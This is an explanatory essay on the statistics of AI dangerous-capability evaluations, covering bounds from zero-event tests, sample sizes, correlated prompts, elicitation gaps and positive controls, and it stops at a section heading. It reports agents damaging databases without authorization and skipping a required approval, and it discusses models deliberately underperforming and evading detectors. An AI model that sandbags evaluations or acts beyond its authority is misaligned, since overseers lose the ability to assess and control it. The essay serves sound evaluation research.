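This is the rule of three, which the statistician James Hanley and the epidemiologist Abby Lippman-Hand explained to doctors in a 1983 paper called *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons who reported operations without complications, but only for more than 30 cases, because the approximation is poor for small numbers. After five failed attempts, the rule gives a bound of 60 percent, while the exact bound is 45 percent.

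An evaluator needs a prior, as in the previous section, to say that the true rate has a 95 percent probability of being below 0.57 percent. The bound alone does not show this. Assuming at the start that every rate from 0 to 100 percent is equally likely gives nearly the same bound, but few people believe that about a dangerous capability. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that prior information is especially valuable when there are no successes, and that priors meant to be neutral can lead to conflicting conclusions. It also warns that a cautious bound can backfire if someone uses it as an estimate in later calculations.

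Suppose one model fails 100 times out of 100, and another succeeds twice in 100 attempts. An evaluator who uses the rule of three for the first and the observed rate for the second would put them at 3 percent and 2 percent. The second model would look safer, even though it is the only one that has done the dangerous thing. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* criticizes this mixing of methods, and adds that combining several rule-of-three bounds compounds their pessimism.

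### How many attempts a test needs

A developer can also reverse the calculation to work out, before testing, how many attempts it needs. To keep the chance of a false negative below 5 percent, n must be at least ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p). That is 299 attempts if a dangerous model would succeed 1 percent of the time, and 2,995 if it would succeed 0.1 percent of the time.

Bandana Kaur, a researcher at APIsec Research Labs, uses a stricter comparison in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*. Few models have a harm rate of exactly zero, and safety reports often claim that a new model is half as likely as its predecessor to produce something harmful. Kaur therefore asks how well a clean result distinguishes a model with rate p from one with rate p/2. Its likelihood ratio is:

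[(1 − p) / (1 − p/2)]^n

With 520 prompts and a p of 0.1 percent, the likelihood ratio is 0.77, which is barely evidence. The table compares the two standards. Its last row assumes even prior odds and a loss ratio of 100, so the likelihood ratio must be 0.01 or less.

| | True rate 1% | True rate 0.1% | True rate 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that 520 attempts all fail | 0.5% | 59.4% | 94.9% |
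| Attempts for a false negative chance below 5% | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 |
| Attempts to tell the rate from half that rate, at L = 100 | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 |

Each time the behavior becomes ten times rarer, the developer needs about ten times as many attempts, so eventually no practical test is large enough. If 100,000 prompts is the most anyone can run, Kaur calculates that a clean result cannot even halve the odds of the higher rate once that rate is below about 0.0014 percent, or one in 72,000. For the standard in the last row, the boundary is higher, about 0.009 percent. Below the boundary, Kaur argues, developers should stop asking for larger benchmarks and rely on other kinds of evidence.

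Kaur does not claim that help with biological or chemical weapons is this rare, because nobody has measured the rates well. How much a rare success matters also depends on whether the user can recognize it. Someone attacking a computer network can run a program 72,000 times and see whether it got in, but a novice with 72,000 laboratory protocols, one of which works, has gained very little without a way to tell which one it is.

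### What existing benchmarks can show

Kaur also compared eight widely used test suites, with between 250 and 2,100 prompts each, against these requirements. Seven are large enough to keep the false negative rate below 5 percent if a dangerous model produces harmful output on 1 percent of prompts, but none is large enough if it does so on only 0.1 percent. At 0.1 percent, a dangerous model would pass the 313-prompt StrongREJECT suite with no harmful output 73 percent of the time.

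Comparing two models is harder. A developer needs about 3,700 prompts per model to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall in the harm rate from 1 percent to 0.5 percent. The suites would detect that fall 15 to 59 percent of the time.

These figures depend only on the size of each suite and on assumed harm rates, so they don't rank the suites by quality. One of the eight, XSTest, contributes 250 safe prompts that test whether a model refuses too much, and another consists of multiple-choice questions. Still, the audit supports the conclusion that safety benchmarks are good at detecting common problems but nearly useless for certifying that a rare one is absent, which is more moderate than the common complaint that they are worthless.

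Tests of AI agents, which carry out software tasks by themselves, often involve far fewer attempts, because each one takes longer and costs more. Khurdi (2026), in *No Task Fails Every Time*, measured what a single attempt can miss. He gave nine models 20 tasks in simulated business software and repeated each task at least eight times, starting each run with a fresh copy of the database. In one task, the agent was supposed to stop until an advisory board had approved a change. A program compared the database before and after each run to find unauthorized damage.

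No model damaged the database on every run of any task. In the main group of models, 13 combinations of model and task sometimes led to damage, and a single run of one of these showed no damage 80 percent of the time on average. In a separate group held back for confirmation, the figure was 57.5 percent, but it came from only five combinations, fewer than the eight Khurdi had required in advance. The most capable model he tested, Claude Opus 4.6, caused damage in 5 of 32 runs of one task. At that rate, a single run would show no damage 84 percent of the time, and an auditor would need about 18 runs to bring the chance of missing the problem below 5 percent.

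Khurdi deliberately wrote tasks on which agents would sometimes go wrong, so his results do not show how often agents cause damage in ordinary use. He also measured misbehavior rather than ability, but the same arithmetic applies to a capability that a model shows only on some attempts. In April 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. A model with a true success rate of 30 percent would fail five times in a row about 17 percent of the time, and AISI had given several of the older models only five runs at the largest computing budget.

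### When the attempts resemble one another

All these calculations assume that attempts are independent, but attempts rarely are. Test writers often produce many prompts from one template. If a model fails to answer the first of 25 rephrased questions about the same laboratory technique, it will probably fail most of the others, so the 25 failures are much weaker evidence than 25 failures on unrelated questions.

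Survey statisticians correct for this with the design effect. If prompts come in groups of m, and ρ (rho) measures how strongly the outcomes within a group are correlated, from 0 to 1, then:

effective number of attempts = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

With groups of 25 and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, so 520 prompts provide about as much information as 153 independent ones. The rule of three then gives a bound of roughly 2 percent rather than 0.57 percent. Kaur treats the formula as a first approximation and recommends a statistical model that includes the correlation directly.

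Sampling a model several times on the same prompt creates the same problem. Kaur's example is the 2023 model card for Claude 2. Anthropic sampled five responses to each of 328 prompts and reported that the model gave a response more harmful than a standard refusal on four of them. That puts the rate per prompt between 0.33 and 3.09 percent. Users receive individual responses, so the rate per response is more relevant to them, but Anthropic did not report in the card how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful.

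A large and varied benchmark can also fail to represent real prompts. Kaur compared the prompts in two popular suites with 9,089 real user queries and found that the test prompts were more than three times as similar to each other as to the queries. The queries came from ordinary users, so the test prompts may still resemble what attackers write. But without some reason to think they do, a bound from the benchmark does not apply to attackers.

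### Better tests instead of more attempts

A developer can get much more out of each failure by using a test that capable models usually pass and incapable ones usually fail. Suppose a team of experts spends a week trying to get a model to do a dangerous task. From experience, such a campaign succeeds with 90 percent of capable models, and wrongly appears to succeed with 10 percent of incapable ones, perhaps because the scorers mistake a plausible plan for a workable one. If the campaign fails, the likelihood ratio is:

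(1 − 0.9) / (1 − 0.1) = 1/9

One failed campaign therefore divides the odds that the model has the capability by nine. Kaur measures this evidence in bits, each of which halves the odds, so a factor of nine is 3.17 bits. Clean benchmark results would take about 4,400 prompts to provide as much evidence, if the dangerous model produced harmful output on one prompt in 1,000 and the acceptable model on one in 2,000. Starting from even odds, three independent failed campaigns would be enough to declare the capability absent at a loss ratio of 100.

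The false alarm rate matters as much as the success rate. If the campaign appeared to succeed with 85 percent of incapable models instead of 10 percent, five failed campaigns would provide only 2.92 bits, less than one failure provides at the 10 percent rate. If it appeared to succeed equally often with capable and incapable models, a failure would provide no evidence. Readers therefore can't tell how much a failure proves when developers report only how often their attacks succeed.

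A hundred prompts from one expert, each chosen based on the last answer, count as one campaign, not a hundred independent attempts. To run a second campaign, the developer has to start again with a different expert who has not seen the first one's work. Kaur thinks counting attempts is where evaluators can most easily make their results look stronger than they are.

The developer also needs evidence for the 90 percent figure. It can run the campaign on a positive control, a model known to have the capability, but a few runs give only a rough estimate. If the campaign succeeds on 9 of 10 runs, the true rate could still be as low as about 61 percent at 95 percent confidence. At that rate, a failed campaign would divide the odds that the capability is present by only 2.3.

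A recent cybersecurity test shows that a good test can sharply separate models. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) reports that both of these OpenAI models broke into a well-defended simulated network in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives the number of runs for GPT-6.2 Astra as 12. The zero-event formula, applied to failures instead of successes, puts that model's true success rate at 78 percent or higher, with 95 percent confidence. If another model failed even three times, it would be hard to argue that the model was as good at this task as GPT-6.2 Astra, but it could still be good enough to attack a network with weaker defenses.

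### Making absence the claim to prove

Researchers usually start from the hypothesis that there is no effect and look for evidence against it. In a test for dangerous capabilities, this means presuming that the capability is absent, so a small or careless test makes the model more likely to pass. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, in *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, reverse the starting point. The evaluator chooses a threshold rate, assumes that the model's true rate is at least that high, and concludes that the capability is absent at that rate only if the results would be very unlikely under this assumption.

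With a threshold of 1 percent and a 5 percent limit on false negatives, 299 straight failures are enough. An evaluator who plans a longer test can allow for an occasional success, since one success in 473 attempts, or two in 628, meets the same standard. Such a result shows that the success rate is below 1 percent, but the successes still prove that the model can do the task.

Allowing some successes makes a safe model less likely to fail the test by chance. A model with a true rate of 0.1 percent, a tenth of the threshold, would have about a 26 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 299 attempts and so failing to qualify. Under the rule that allows two successes in 628 attempts, its chance of failing to qualify falls to about 3 percent. The power of the test here is the probability that it clears a model whose true rate is below the threshold.

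An evaluator can sometimes stop a long test early by using a sequential test, which updates the likelihood ratio after every attempt and ends when the ratio crosses one of two preset thresholds. For example, a test might compare a success rate of 1 percent with one of 0.1 percent, with a 5 percent limit on each type of error. Each failure multiplies the ratio by 0.991, and each success multiplies it by 10. After 326 failures in a row, the ratio is low enough to conclude that the higher rate is absent. It takes about 254 more failures to offset one success, and two early successes end the test in favor of the higher rate.

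A model with a true rate of 0.1 percent would need about 400 attempts on average, instead of the fixed test's 628. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi find savings of up to 40 percent when the capability is truly absent. An evaluator can't get the same savings by running an ordinary test and stopping when the results look good, because the 5 percent limit holds only if the stopping rule was planned in advance.

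Developers usually test for many capabilities at once, which creates more chances for error. If a model has 20 dangerous capabilities, each right at its threshold, and each test has a 5 percent false negative rate, the chance of missing at least one is about 64 percent. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error by the number of tests. With 20 tests, the limit for each would be 0.25 percent, and the number of consecutive failures needed at a 1 percent threshold would rise from 299 to 597. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also derive a correction based on the Simes method, which ranks the results and applies progressively looser limits to the weaker ones.

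This is consistent with Vaccaro and colleagues' preference for lenient corrections, because their studies start from the hypothesis that the model gives no help, so a strict correction makes danger harder to find. When the starting hypothesis is that the capability is present, a strict correction makes it harder to declare the capability absent.

Whether a correction is necessary depends on the decision. If the developer will release a model without stronger safeguards only when all 20 tests rule out the capabilities they test for, a model with even one of those capabilities has at most a 5 percent chance of being released that way without any correction. The correction matters when each finding has its own consequence, such as when the developer might remove the filter on biology questions but keep the one on hacking.

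Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied their methods to published evaluations and found that several widely cited negative results came from tests too small for the thresholds their policy claims implied.

### Why "no significant difference" does not show absence

Human uplift trials compare volunteers who work with AI to volunteers who work without it. The largest one in a biology laboratory, the 153-person trial mentioned earlier, shows that a negative result may prove little.

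In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong, Kleinman and colleagues gave novices eight weeks to complete tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. Of the 77 with access to AI models, 4 (5.2 percent) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 (6.6 percent) of the 76 who had only the internet. The difference was far from statistically significant.

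The 95 percent interval for the ratio of the two success rates, however, runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the results are compatible with AI making novices anywhere from about a quarter as likely to succeed to more than two and a half times as likely. The researchers had expected about 19 percent of the internet group to finish. Because so few participants succeeded, the trial had only about 36 percent power to detect a doubling of the odds. Its null result is therefore about 0.64/0.95, or 0.67, times as likely if AI doubles the odds as if it has no effect. If those two possibilities were equally likely beforehand, the result would justify a finding of absence only if a false negative were at most about one and a half times as bad as a false positive.

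Other results from the trial suggest that the models helped somewhat. The AI group did better at growing cells (69 percent succeeded, compared with 55 percent of the other group), and more of its members reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. A pooled analysis of all the tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

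Vaccaro and colleagues recommend equivalence testing to support a claim of absence. Researchers first set an upper and a lower limit by deciding how large an effect would matter in each direction. They then run two one-sided tests, one of the hypothesis that the true effect is at or above the upper limit and one of the hypothesis that it is at or below the lower limit. They can say that any effect is too small to matter only if they reject both hypotheses. The upper limit is the important one for safety, because people don't need protection from a model that makes attackers less effective.

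Whether a trial rules out a dangerous effect can depend on how large an increase in success counts as dangerous. The laboratory trial's interval ends at 2.62, so it rules out a fivefold increase, the limit Vaccaro and colleagues use as an example, but not a doubling. The finding covers only novices using models from mid-2025 after four hours of training in their use. Forty percent of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to examine, and Hong and colleagues caution against treating their results as a worst-case estimate.

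The same problem can appear within a study that finds a large effect overall. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to AI raised novices' accuracy on computer-based biology tasks from about 5 percent to over 17 percent. On one benchmark, a long-form virology test, the average score was 0.582 without AI and 0.534 with it, which the study describes as "statistically similar." These scores would support a finding of no uplift on virology only if the uncertainty interval for the difference excluded every increase large enough to matter.

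### Capabilities that are not rates

A success rate averages over tasks as well as attempts, and the average can hide what a model can do. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports that the model succeeded on 39 percent of the "Hard" challenges in one of the company's hacking tests. A figure like that could mean that a model has a 39 percent chance on every target, or that it always breaks into 39 percent of targets and never into the rest. In the second case, a thousand failures against one target would be no evidence about whether the model could break into the next. GPT-6 Astra solved none of the "Elite" challenges, which is better understood as evidence of the level it has reached than as a success rate of zero.

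*Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (2024) models danger as a level, with each test having some chance of detecting it. The hardest thing a model has done then sets a lower bound on how dangerous it is. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) argues that evaluations cannot set an upper bound. This is right if the bound must cover every method anyone might ever use. A well-designed test can still provide strong evidence about what a model would do with specified tools and effort, which is often what a release decision requires.

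Many tests also measure a substitute for the capability. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) gives the example of testing whether a model helps someone pass a multiple-choice test on making a pathogen, because evaluators cannot observe whether it would help an amateur build a biological weapon. Adding a thousand questions would give a more precise estimate of performance on the test, but it would not show how closely the test tracks the danger.

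Exercises with real experts or real laboratory work resemble the danger more closely, but they involve few people. According to Hong and colleagues, the few earlier studies of hands-on laboratory work with AI were mostly short or had ten participants or fewer. If ten volunteers with AI access all fail, the success rate among people like them could still be as high as 26 percent. A small expert exercise can make up for its size if capable models nearly always pass it, for the reasons Kaur gives, but the developer must have measured how often they do. Without that measurement, no one knows how much weight to give a report that the experts found nothing.

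### When the method itself may be wrong

Every bound so far holds only if the evaluation method works. The scoring program might have a bug, the prompts might miss the only approach that succeeds, or the model might be underperforming on purpose. Repeating the evaluation would not fix any of these problems.

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show how to include them. When a safety analysis gives a probability of disaster, they argue, it really gives the probability of disaster if the analysis is sound. The overall probability has two parts:

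P(present) = P(present if sound) × P(sound) + P(present if unsound) × P(unsound)

Suppose an evaluator calculates a 0.1 percent probability that a model has a capability, but thinks there is a 5 percent chance that the method is unsound. If it is, its clean results are worthless, and the evaluator is back at the probability from before the tests, say 10 percent. The overall probability is then:

(0.1% × 0.95) + (10% × 0.05) ≈ 0.6%

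Nearly all of this total comes from the second part. If the evaluator ran enough extra tests to cut the calculated probability from 0.1 percent to 0.01 percent, the total would fall only to about 0.51 percent. No amount of extra testing could bring it below 0.5 percent, which is low enough for a loss ratio of 100 but not for one of 1,000. Halving the chance that the method is unsound would instead lower the total to about 0.35 percent.

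The 5 percent is a guess, and Ord and colleagues admit that such numbers are very hard to estimate. They offer some evidence that serious flaws are common enough to matter. They cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1 and 1 percent of medical papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as those in top journals. The 1954 nuclear test Castle Bravo yielded 15 megatons instead of the 4 to 8 that American physicists had predicted, because their model left out the reactions of one form of lithium. A particle collider in New York also ran for five years based on a safety argument with a gap that its reviewers had missed.

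Ord and colleagues argue that when an analysis puts a risk close to zero, doubt about the analysis pushes the estimate up, because the true risk can't be much lower. This is their answer to the objection that a flaw could just as easily mean that the true risk is lower than calculated, though they agree that this can happen in general.

A second, independent argument can shrink the doubt left by the first, though it can't eliminate it. This is the reply to another objection, that the approach is hopeless because any argument could be wrong. A later safety review of the Large Hadron Collider used several arguments in this way to address the fear that the machine might create a dangerous black hole. It argued that such black holes would decay, and that stable ones probably couldn't lose their electric charge, which they would have to do to be dangerous. It also argued that even stable, neutral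 ones would grow too slowly to threaten the Earth, or else would already have destroyed stars that astronomers can still see. Each argument covers the case in which the earlier ones fail. An evaluator whose only argument is a long list of failed prompts has no other argument to rely on if that one is wrong.

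## The elicitation gap and the strength of the test

An evaluation can also miss a function or capability because the test is too weak to elicit it. Medicine has an explicit rule that in the apnea test, the last step of the brain-death examination, a patient's failure to breathe counts only if the stimulus to breathe was strong enough.

### How the apnea test works

Carbon dioxide makes the blood and the fluid around the brain more acidic. Sensors in the medulla, the lowest part of the brainstem, detect the acid and trigger breathing. *The effect of incorporating an arterial pH target during apnea test* (Migdady, Amin and colleagues, 2021) reports that even a small fall in the fluid's pH, from 7.30 to 7.25, doubles the rate at which air reaches the lungs. A ventilator keeps removing carbon dioxide, so a patient on one may not breathe unaided even if the medulla works. During the apnea test,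 doctors let the gas build up to a level that, according to Spears and colleagues, stimulates the breathing centers as much as possible. A lack of oxygen would also stimulate breathing, but it could injure any living brain tissue, so doctors supply oxygen throughout.

Guideline Central's *Pediatric and Adult Brain Death/Death by Neurologic Criteria* (2023) sets out the procedure in the current US guideline. Doctors first bring the carbon dioxide in the patient's arteries to a normal pressure of 35 to 45 mmHg and the blood's pH to between 7.35 and 7.45. They give pure oxygen for at least 10 minutes, then usually disconnect the ventilator and deliver oxygen through a thin tube in the windpipe. They watch the chest and abdomen for any movement, and take a blood sample after 8 to 10 minutes. The result is consistent with brain death only if all of these are true:

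- the patient has not taken a single breath
- the blood's pH is below 7.30
- carbon dioxide is at least 60 mmHg, and at least 20 mmHg above where it started

Some patients with lung disease always have high carbon dioxide. For them, doctors measure the rise of 20 mmHg from the patient's usual level, and if they don't know that level, they must add an ancillary test.

Doctors have to stop the test if the patient's blood pressure or oxygen falls too low, or if the heartbeat becomes dangerously irregular. If they stop when carbon dioxide has reached only 50 mmHg, a patient who would have started breathing at 55 looks exactly like one who will never breathe again. Suthar and colleagues call such a result indeterminate.

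In practice, doctors sometimes cannot complete an apnea test or get a conclusive result. Spears and colleagues cite studies in which up to 7 percent of patients were too unstable to start the test, and doctors abandoned between 1.6 and 4.8 percent of tests because of complications. Migdady and colleagues reviewed 98 apnea tests at the Cleveland Clinic and found 9 inconclusive, 4 of them because carbon dioxide had not risen enough. One of those four patients went 12 minutes without a breath, but carbon dioxide rose only from 41 to 51 mmHg. All nine patients had ancillary tests. No patient breathed during any of the 98 tests, but the study included only people whom doctors eventually declared dead, so we can't infer from it how often patients breathe during the test.

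In a Hungarian case, an adequate stimulus revealed brainstem function that reflex tests had missed. *Detection of spontaneous breathing during an apnea test* (Chen, Lovas and colleagues, 2024) describes a 55-year-old man with a brain hemorrhage whose pupils did not react to light and who had no corneal, cough or eye-movement reflexes. About four minutes into the apnea test, he began to breathe. Examinations over the next two days found the same combination of breathing and absent reflexes. If his doctors had stopped the test after three minutes, they would have had no sign that any of his brainstem still worked.

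The likelihood ratio expresses the same principle for any test for absence. Suppose that no incapable model would pass a test and that, with strong elicitation, 90 percent of capable models would. A failure then has a likelihood ratio of 0.1, which from even odds justifies a finding of absence at a loss ratio of up to 10. If weak elicitation lets only 40 percent of capable models pass, the likelihood ratio is 0.6, and a failure justifies that finding only at a loss ratio of up to about 1.7, even though the evaluator sees the same result.

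### What closes the elicitation gap

The elicitation gap is the difference between what a model showed in a test and what it could do with the best available elicitation. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic studies of AI, argues that a claim about a model's capabilities is a claim about a testing configuration unless it says how the researchers elicited them. It cites a 2024 finding by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, that on some agent tasks changing the elicitation affected the results much more than changing the model version.

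The easiest method is better prompting, such as asking the model to plan or to divide a task into steps. Tools help with work that a model cannot do in text alone. The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists a command line, a programming environment and internet access, along with scaffolds that lead a model through repeated rounds of action and correction. Evaluators can also have several copies of a model criticize one another's work. The institute cites research in which methods like these improved performance as much as using five to twenty times the computing power for training would have.

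Another method is to have the model produce many answers and have someone pick the best, or to let it work longer on a single attempt. Both cost money, and a test that stops when the money runs out may miss a capability that more spending would have revealed.

Expert users can write more precise prompts and, often more importantly, recognize wrong answers. In the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, many novices never showed the model an image, which an experienced user might have done on the first day. A trial with novices can therefore be a fair test of what novices would achieve but a poor test of what the model can contribute.

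Fine-tuning, or further training on examples of the task, changes the model itself. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026), a theoretical study of the limits of AI evaluation, points out that fine-tuning can therefore expose abilities that no test of the unchanged model would reveal. *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, an essay from the nonprofit AI safety group Redwood Research, says that very few training examples are enough to remove a model's refusals. Teaching a model to make full use of a complex skill is harder, for reasons discussed below.

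### How large the gap can be

In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues at the AI Security Institute (2026) measured how models perform when they can use more tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes. They ran models released between April 2025 and April 2026 on seven benchmarks in software, mathematics, medicine, general expert knowledge and cybersecurity, allowing between ten and a thousand times the usual number of tokens. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions, they raised the limit from a typical 64,000 tokens to 5 million. When a model's working memory filled up, it wrote a summary and continued from that. On the five benchmarks outside cybersecurity, it could also submit up to 999 answers per attempt.

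Scores kept rising well beyond the usual budgets on Humanity's Last Exam, FrontierMath, TerminalBench (command-line tasks) and the cybersecurity tests, but rose less on some of the other benchmarks. Letting the model submit again helped on every benchmark where the researchers studied it. Telling it whether each answer was correct helped most on Humanity's Last Exam and SWE-Bench Pro, a software benchmark. Evaluators should give this feedback if a real attacker would have it, as someone breaking into a computer usually does.

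McFadyen and colleagues also found that newer models usually scored higher at large budgets, solving harder tasks more reliably. An evaluator who uses the same budget for every model may therefore underestimate each new model by more than the last. This makes it risky to reuse a test that was adequate a year ago, even if nobody has found a flaw in it.

A larger budget doesn't help if the model stops before using it. Kang, Gwon and Park (2026), in *Stopping Is Not the Limit*, gave two openly available Chinese models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and MiMo-V2.6-Pro, 41 known flaws in V8, the program that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The models had to write code that exploited each flaw, and a grading program checked for 16 levels of success, up to running any code the attacker chooses. Each model could take up to 2,000 turns, but when the researchers let it stop on its own, it stopped early in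 more than 90 percent of runs, often after writing that further progress was infeasible.

Kang and colleagues then replied to each such message with a fixed request to continue, and let the models summarize their work when their memory filled up. The average number of levels reached rose from 3.07 to 4.90 for DeepSeek and from 3.02 to 5.39 for MiMo. The researchers noticed that the models' summaries often described a goal as impossible, and that models restarting from such a summary tended to give up sooner. They therefore changed the instructions so that a model would write that it had not yet found a way to reach the goal. They also made a model restart from a summary whenever four of its last 20 responses were attempts to stop.

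They used a second measure for the 21 flaws that a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, had already exploited fully. It counts the levels a model reached in at least one of three runs. MiMo's scores were:

| How MiMo was run | Share of levels reached |
|---|---|
| It stopped when it chose to | 32.4% |
| It continued, with ordinary summaries | 53.3% |
| It continued, with the revised summaries and restarts | 67.0% |

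A test that ended when MiMo stopped on its own would have found less than half of what the same model could do, and none of the improvement came from retraining. MiMo's highest figure is also above the 58.6 percent that Kang and colleagues calculated for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, but GPT-5.5 had only 300 turns, so the comparison does not show that MiMo is the better hacker. A developer could therefore rank two models in the wrong order by eliciting one of them harder than the other.

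A model's own judgment that something is impossible is weak evidence that the capability is absent. In the cases that Kang and colleagues could compare, DeepSeek later achieved 10.6 percent of the capabilities it had declared impossible, and MiMo 13.7 percent. These rates are about half those in runs without such a declaration, so the judgments had some value as evidence, though the researchers note that a stalled search could have caused both the declaration and the failure.

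The gap was smaller on the harder flaws. Continuing added 2.44 levels to DeepSeek's average on the 21 flaws that Mythos Preview had fully exploited, but only 1.20 on the other 20. Better elicitation seems to help most when a task is just beyond what a model achieves unaided, as it would be for a model near a capability threshold. Neither research team tried to find the most that elicitation can achieve. McFadyen and colleagues describe the results of their simple methods as a lower bound, and an attacker who could also fine-tune a model might do better.

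### Bounding an attacker and bounding the model

Redwood Research distinguishes two purposes of elicitation that use similar methods. In human-bounding elicitation, evaluators stand in for a hostile user to put an upper limit on what a person could get a model to do by prompting it, building tools around it or retraining it. In generalization-bounding elicitation, they put an upper limit on what the model might do if something in its everyday use brought out dangerous behavior that the tests had not. They do this by building a version of the model that is at least as dangerous as the real one might turn out to be.

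A company that offers a chatbot to the public has to worry mostly about hostile users. If it also lets a model work unsupervised on the company's own software, it needs to know what the model might do when no one is trying to misuse it. If a team of expert hackers tries and fails to get a dangerous result from the model, that is fairly good evidence that hostile users would fail too, but it may be little evidence of how the model would behave unsupervised.

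For the second question, evaluators can prompt a helpful-only model. This works if training the model to be helpful would have exposed and corrected whatever holds it back in the test. Such training probably would have corrected a general reluctance to discuss harmful subjects. Redwood Research gives a less obvious example, in which a model asked to fool a detector writes what a human would write instead of working out what would fool the detector. A model could also deliberately underperform on a few important tasks, which the next section covers.

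Evaluators can instead fine-tune the model on the dangerous skill, but the training has to reward the model's best performance. People who write the training examples may do the task less well than the model could. Redwood Research notes that AI agents on RE-Bench, a set of machine learning research tasks, checked their scores about eight times as often as human experts did. Training the agents to imitate the experts might therefore make them worse. Good examples are also expensive, and a handful may not be enough. Redwood Research concludes that how well elicitation works is a messy empirical question, which seems right because so much depends on the model and the skill.

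### When an evaluator's failure limits an attacker

For hostile users, the argument is simpler: if skilled evaluators tried hard to elicit a capability and failed, a less skilled attacker would fail too. It depends on several premises, some much safer to assume than others.

The evaluators have to be at least as capable as the attackers. Redwood Research compares a team of 100 full-time contractors with all the lone terrorists likely to try, and judges that the team would be larger and more skilled. That is plausible for lone terrorists, but not for a government's hackers or for everyone who downloads an open model. Numbers matter as well as skill, because only one attacker has to succeed. If 1,000 people each had an independent 1 percent chance of finding a working method, at least one would almost certainly find it, while an expert team with a 50 percent chance would miss it half the time.

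Some developers have adopted this premise as policy. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a framework under which the resources spent on elicitation should reflect those available to the relevant attackers. Its elicitation methods include fine-tuning and teams of cooperating models. The reviewers gave the framework 75 percent on this criterion. They wanted to know what resources the developer assumed attackers would have and how much computing power it used for fine-tuning. Without those figures, an outsider can't check whether the developer's effort exceeds an attacker's.

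Evaluators also need at least as much access to the model as an attacker would have. This is usually the easiest premise to satisfy, since a developer can test a helpful-only version and retrain it, while customers can use only the released version. The developer loses this advantage if someone steals the model or if it publishes the weights. Outside evaluators may not have this access.

Another weakness is that elicitation keeps improving after the test ends. MiMo gained almost 14 percentage points from a new way of writing summaries, so a careful evaluator using the previous method would have published a limit that was already too low. Redwood Research accepts that no team can substitute for the whole machine learning research community. It recommends testing again as methods improve, and notes that evaluators can use the same published research as attackers. Retesting works for a model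 that stays on the developer's own servers, where the company can respond to what it finds, but it helps little once other people have copies of the weights.

The argument also assumes that more elicitation never hides an ability. *What Lies Beyond Perception* formally assumes this in its theory, but acknowledges that a different prompt can suppress an ability as well as bring one out. McFadyen and colleagues likewise cite studies in which longer attempts made performance worse. Evaluators can address this by trying several configurations and using the model's best result on each task. An average across configurations would understate what an attacker could do, because an attacker needs only one that works.

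Finally, the task in the test must be no harder than the real one. An attacker can choose the weakest target, ask a friend for help or do the difficult step by hand. If evaluators require the model to do everything alone, it may fail at a task no attacker would attempt. They can reduce this problem by giving the model hints or completing steps for it, and recording how much help it needed.

Together, the premises can support a claim about a specified kind of attacker over the next few months, but they are too weak to support one about everyone who might ever use the model.

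### How evaluators check their own elicitation

The AI Security Institute has tried to make elicitation less dependent on individual skill. Over two months, its researchers wrote a checklist for all their teams, covering areas such as hacking and criminal misuse. Under the checklist, teams establish a baseline, decide in advance how to analyze the results, and run a pilot. They keep test questions out of the material they use to improve their prompts. They also look for obvious failures, such as a model that isn't using its tools properly, and fix them before drawing conclusions. Teams record the methods that failed as well as those that worked, so that colleagues don't repeat the failures.

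The institute also varies elicitation to represent attackers with different technical skills, subject knowledge and computing budgets. This is more informative than a single score. A model that succeeds only with an elaborate scaffold and an expert operator may be safe in the hands of amateurs today, but the institute suggests that such results could also help forecast what future models will do more easily.

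A checklist can make evaluators more consistent, but they can't use it to determine whether their best effort was good enough. For that they need a positive control, a case known to have the capability. Doctors use something similar when they suspect a paralyzing drug is still in a patient's body. They can stimulate a nerve electrically and see whether the muscle twitches. If it doesn't, they can't infer anything about the brain from the patient's failure to move.

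In AI, evaluators can make a positive control by deliberately limiting a capable model. For example, they train it to perform well only when the prompt contains a password, then see whether a team without the password can recover the ability. *What Lies Beyond Perception* cites a 2025 study in which prompting alone recovered it. Redwood Research recommends repeating the experiment with several kinds of limitation, but points out that researchers built all of them on purpose, and a model that underperforms for some other reason may respond differently. The experiment can also recover only abilities that someone has already seen. If nobody has ever got a model to learn a job over a month, evaluators can't hide that ability and test whether elicitation finds it.

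A stronger model can serve as a control by showing that a task is possible. Mythos Preview had fully exploited 21 of the flaws that Kang and colleagues used, so a weaker model's failure on those cannot be due to an impossible task, though its failure on the other 20 might be. But a much stronger model may succeed with almost any prompt, so its success is weak evidence that the elicitation would work on a model that has only just acquired the ability. If a healthy volunteer breathed during an apnea test, that would show that the doctor can recognize a breath, but not that 60 mmHg of carbon dioxide is enough to stimulate a badly injured brainstem. The most useful control is therefore a model only slightly above the capability threshold.

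### Why no test of a model has an equivalent of 60 mmHg

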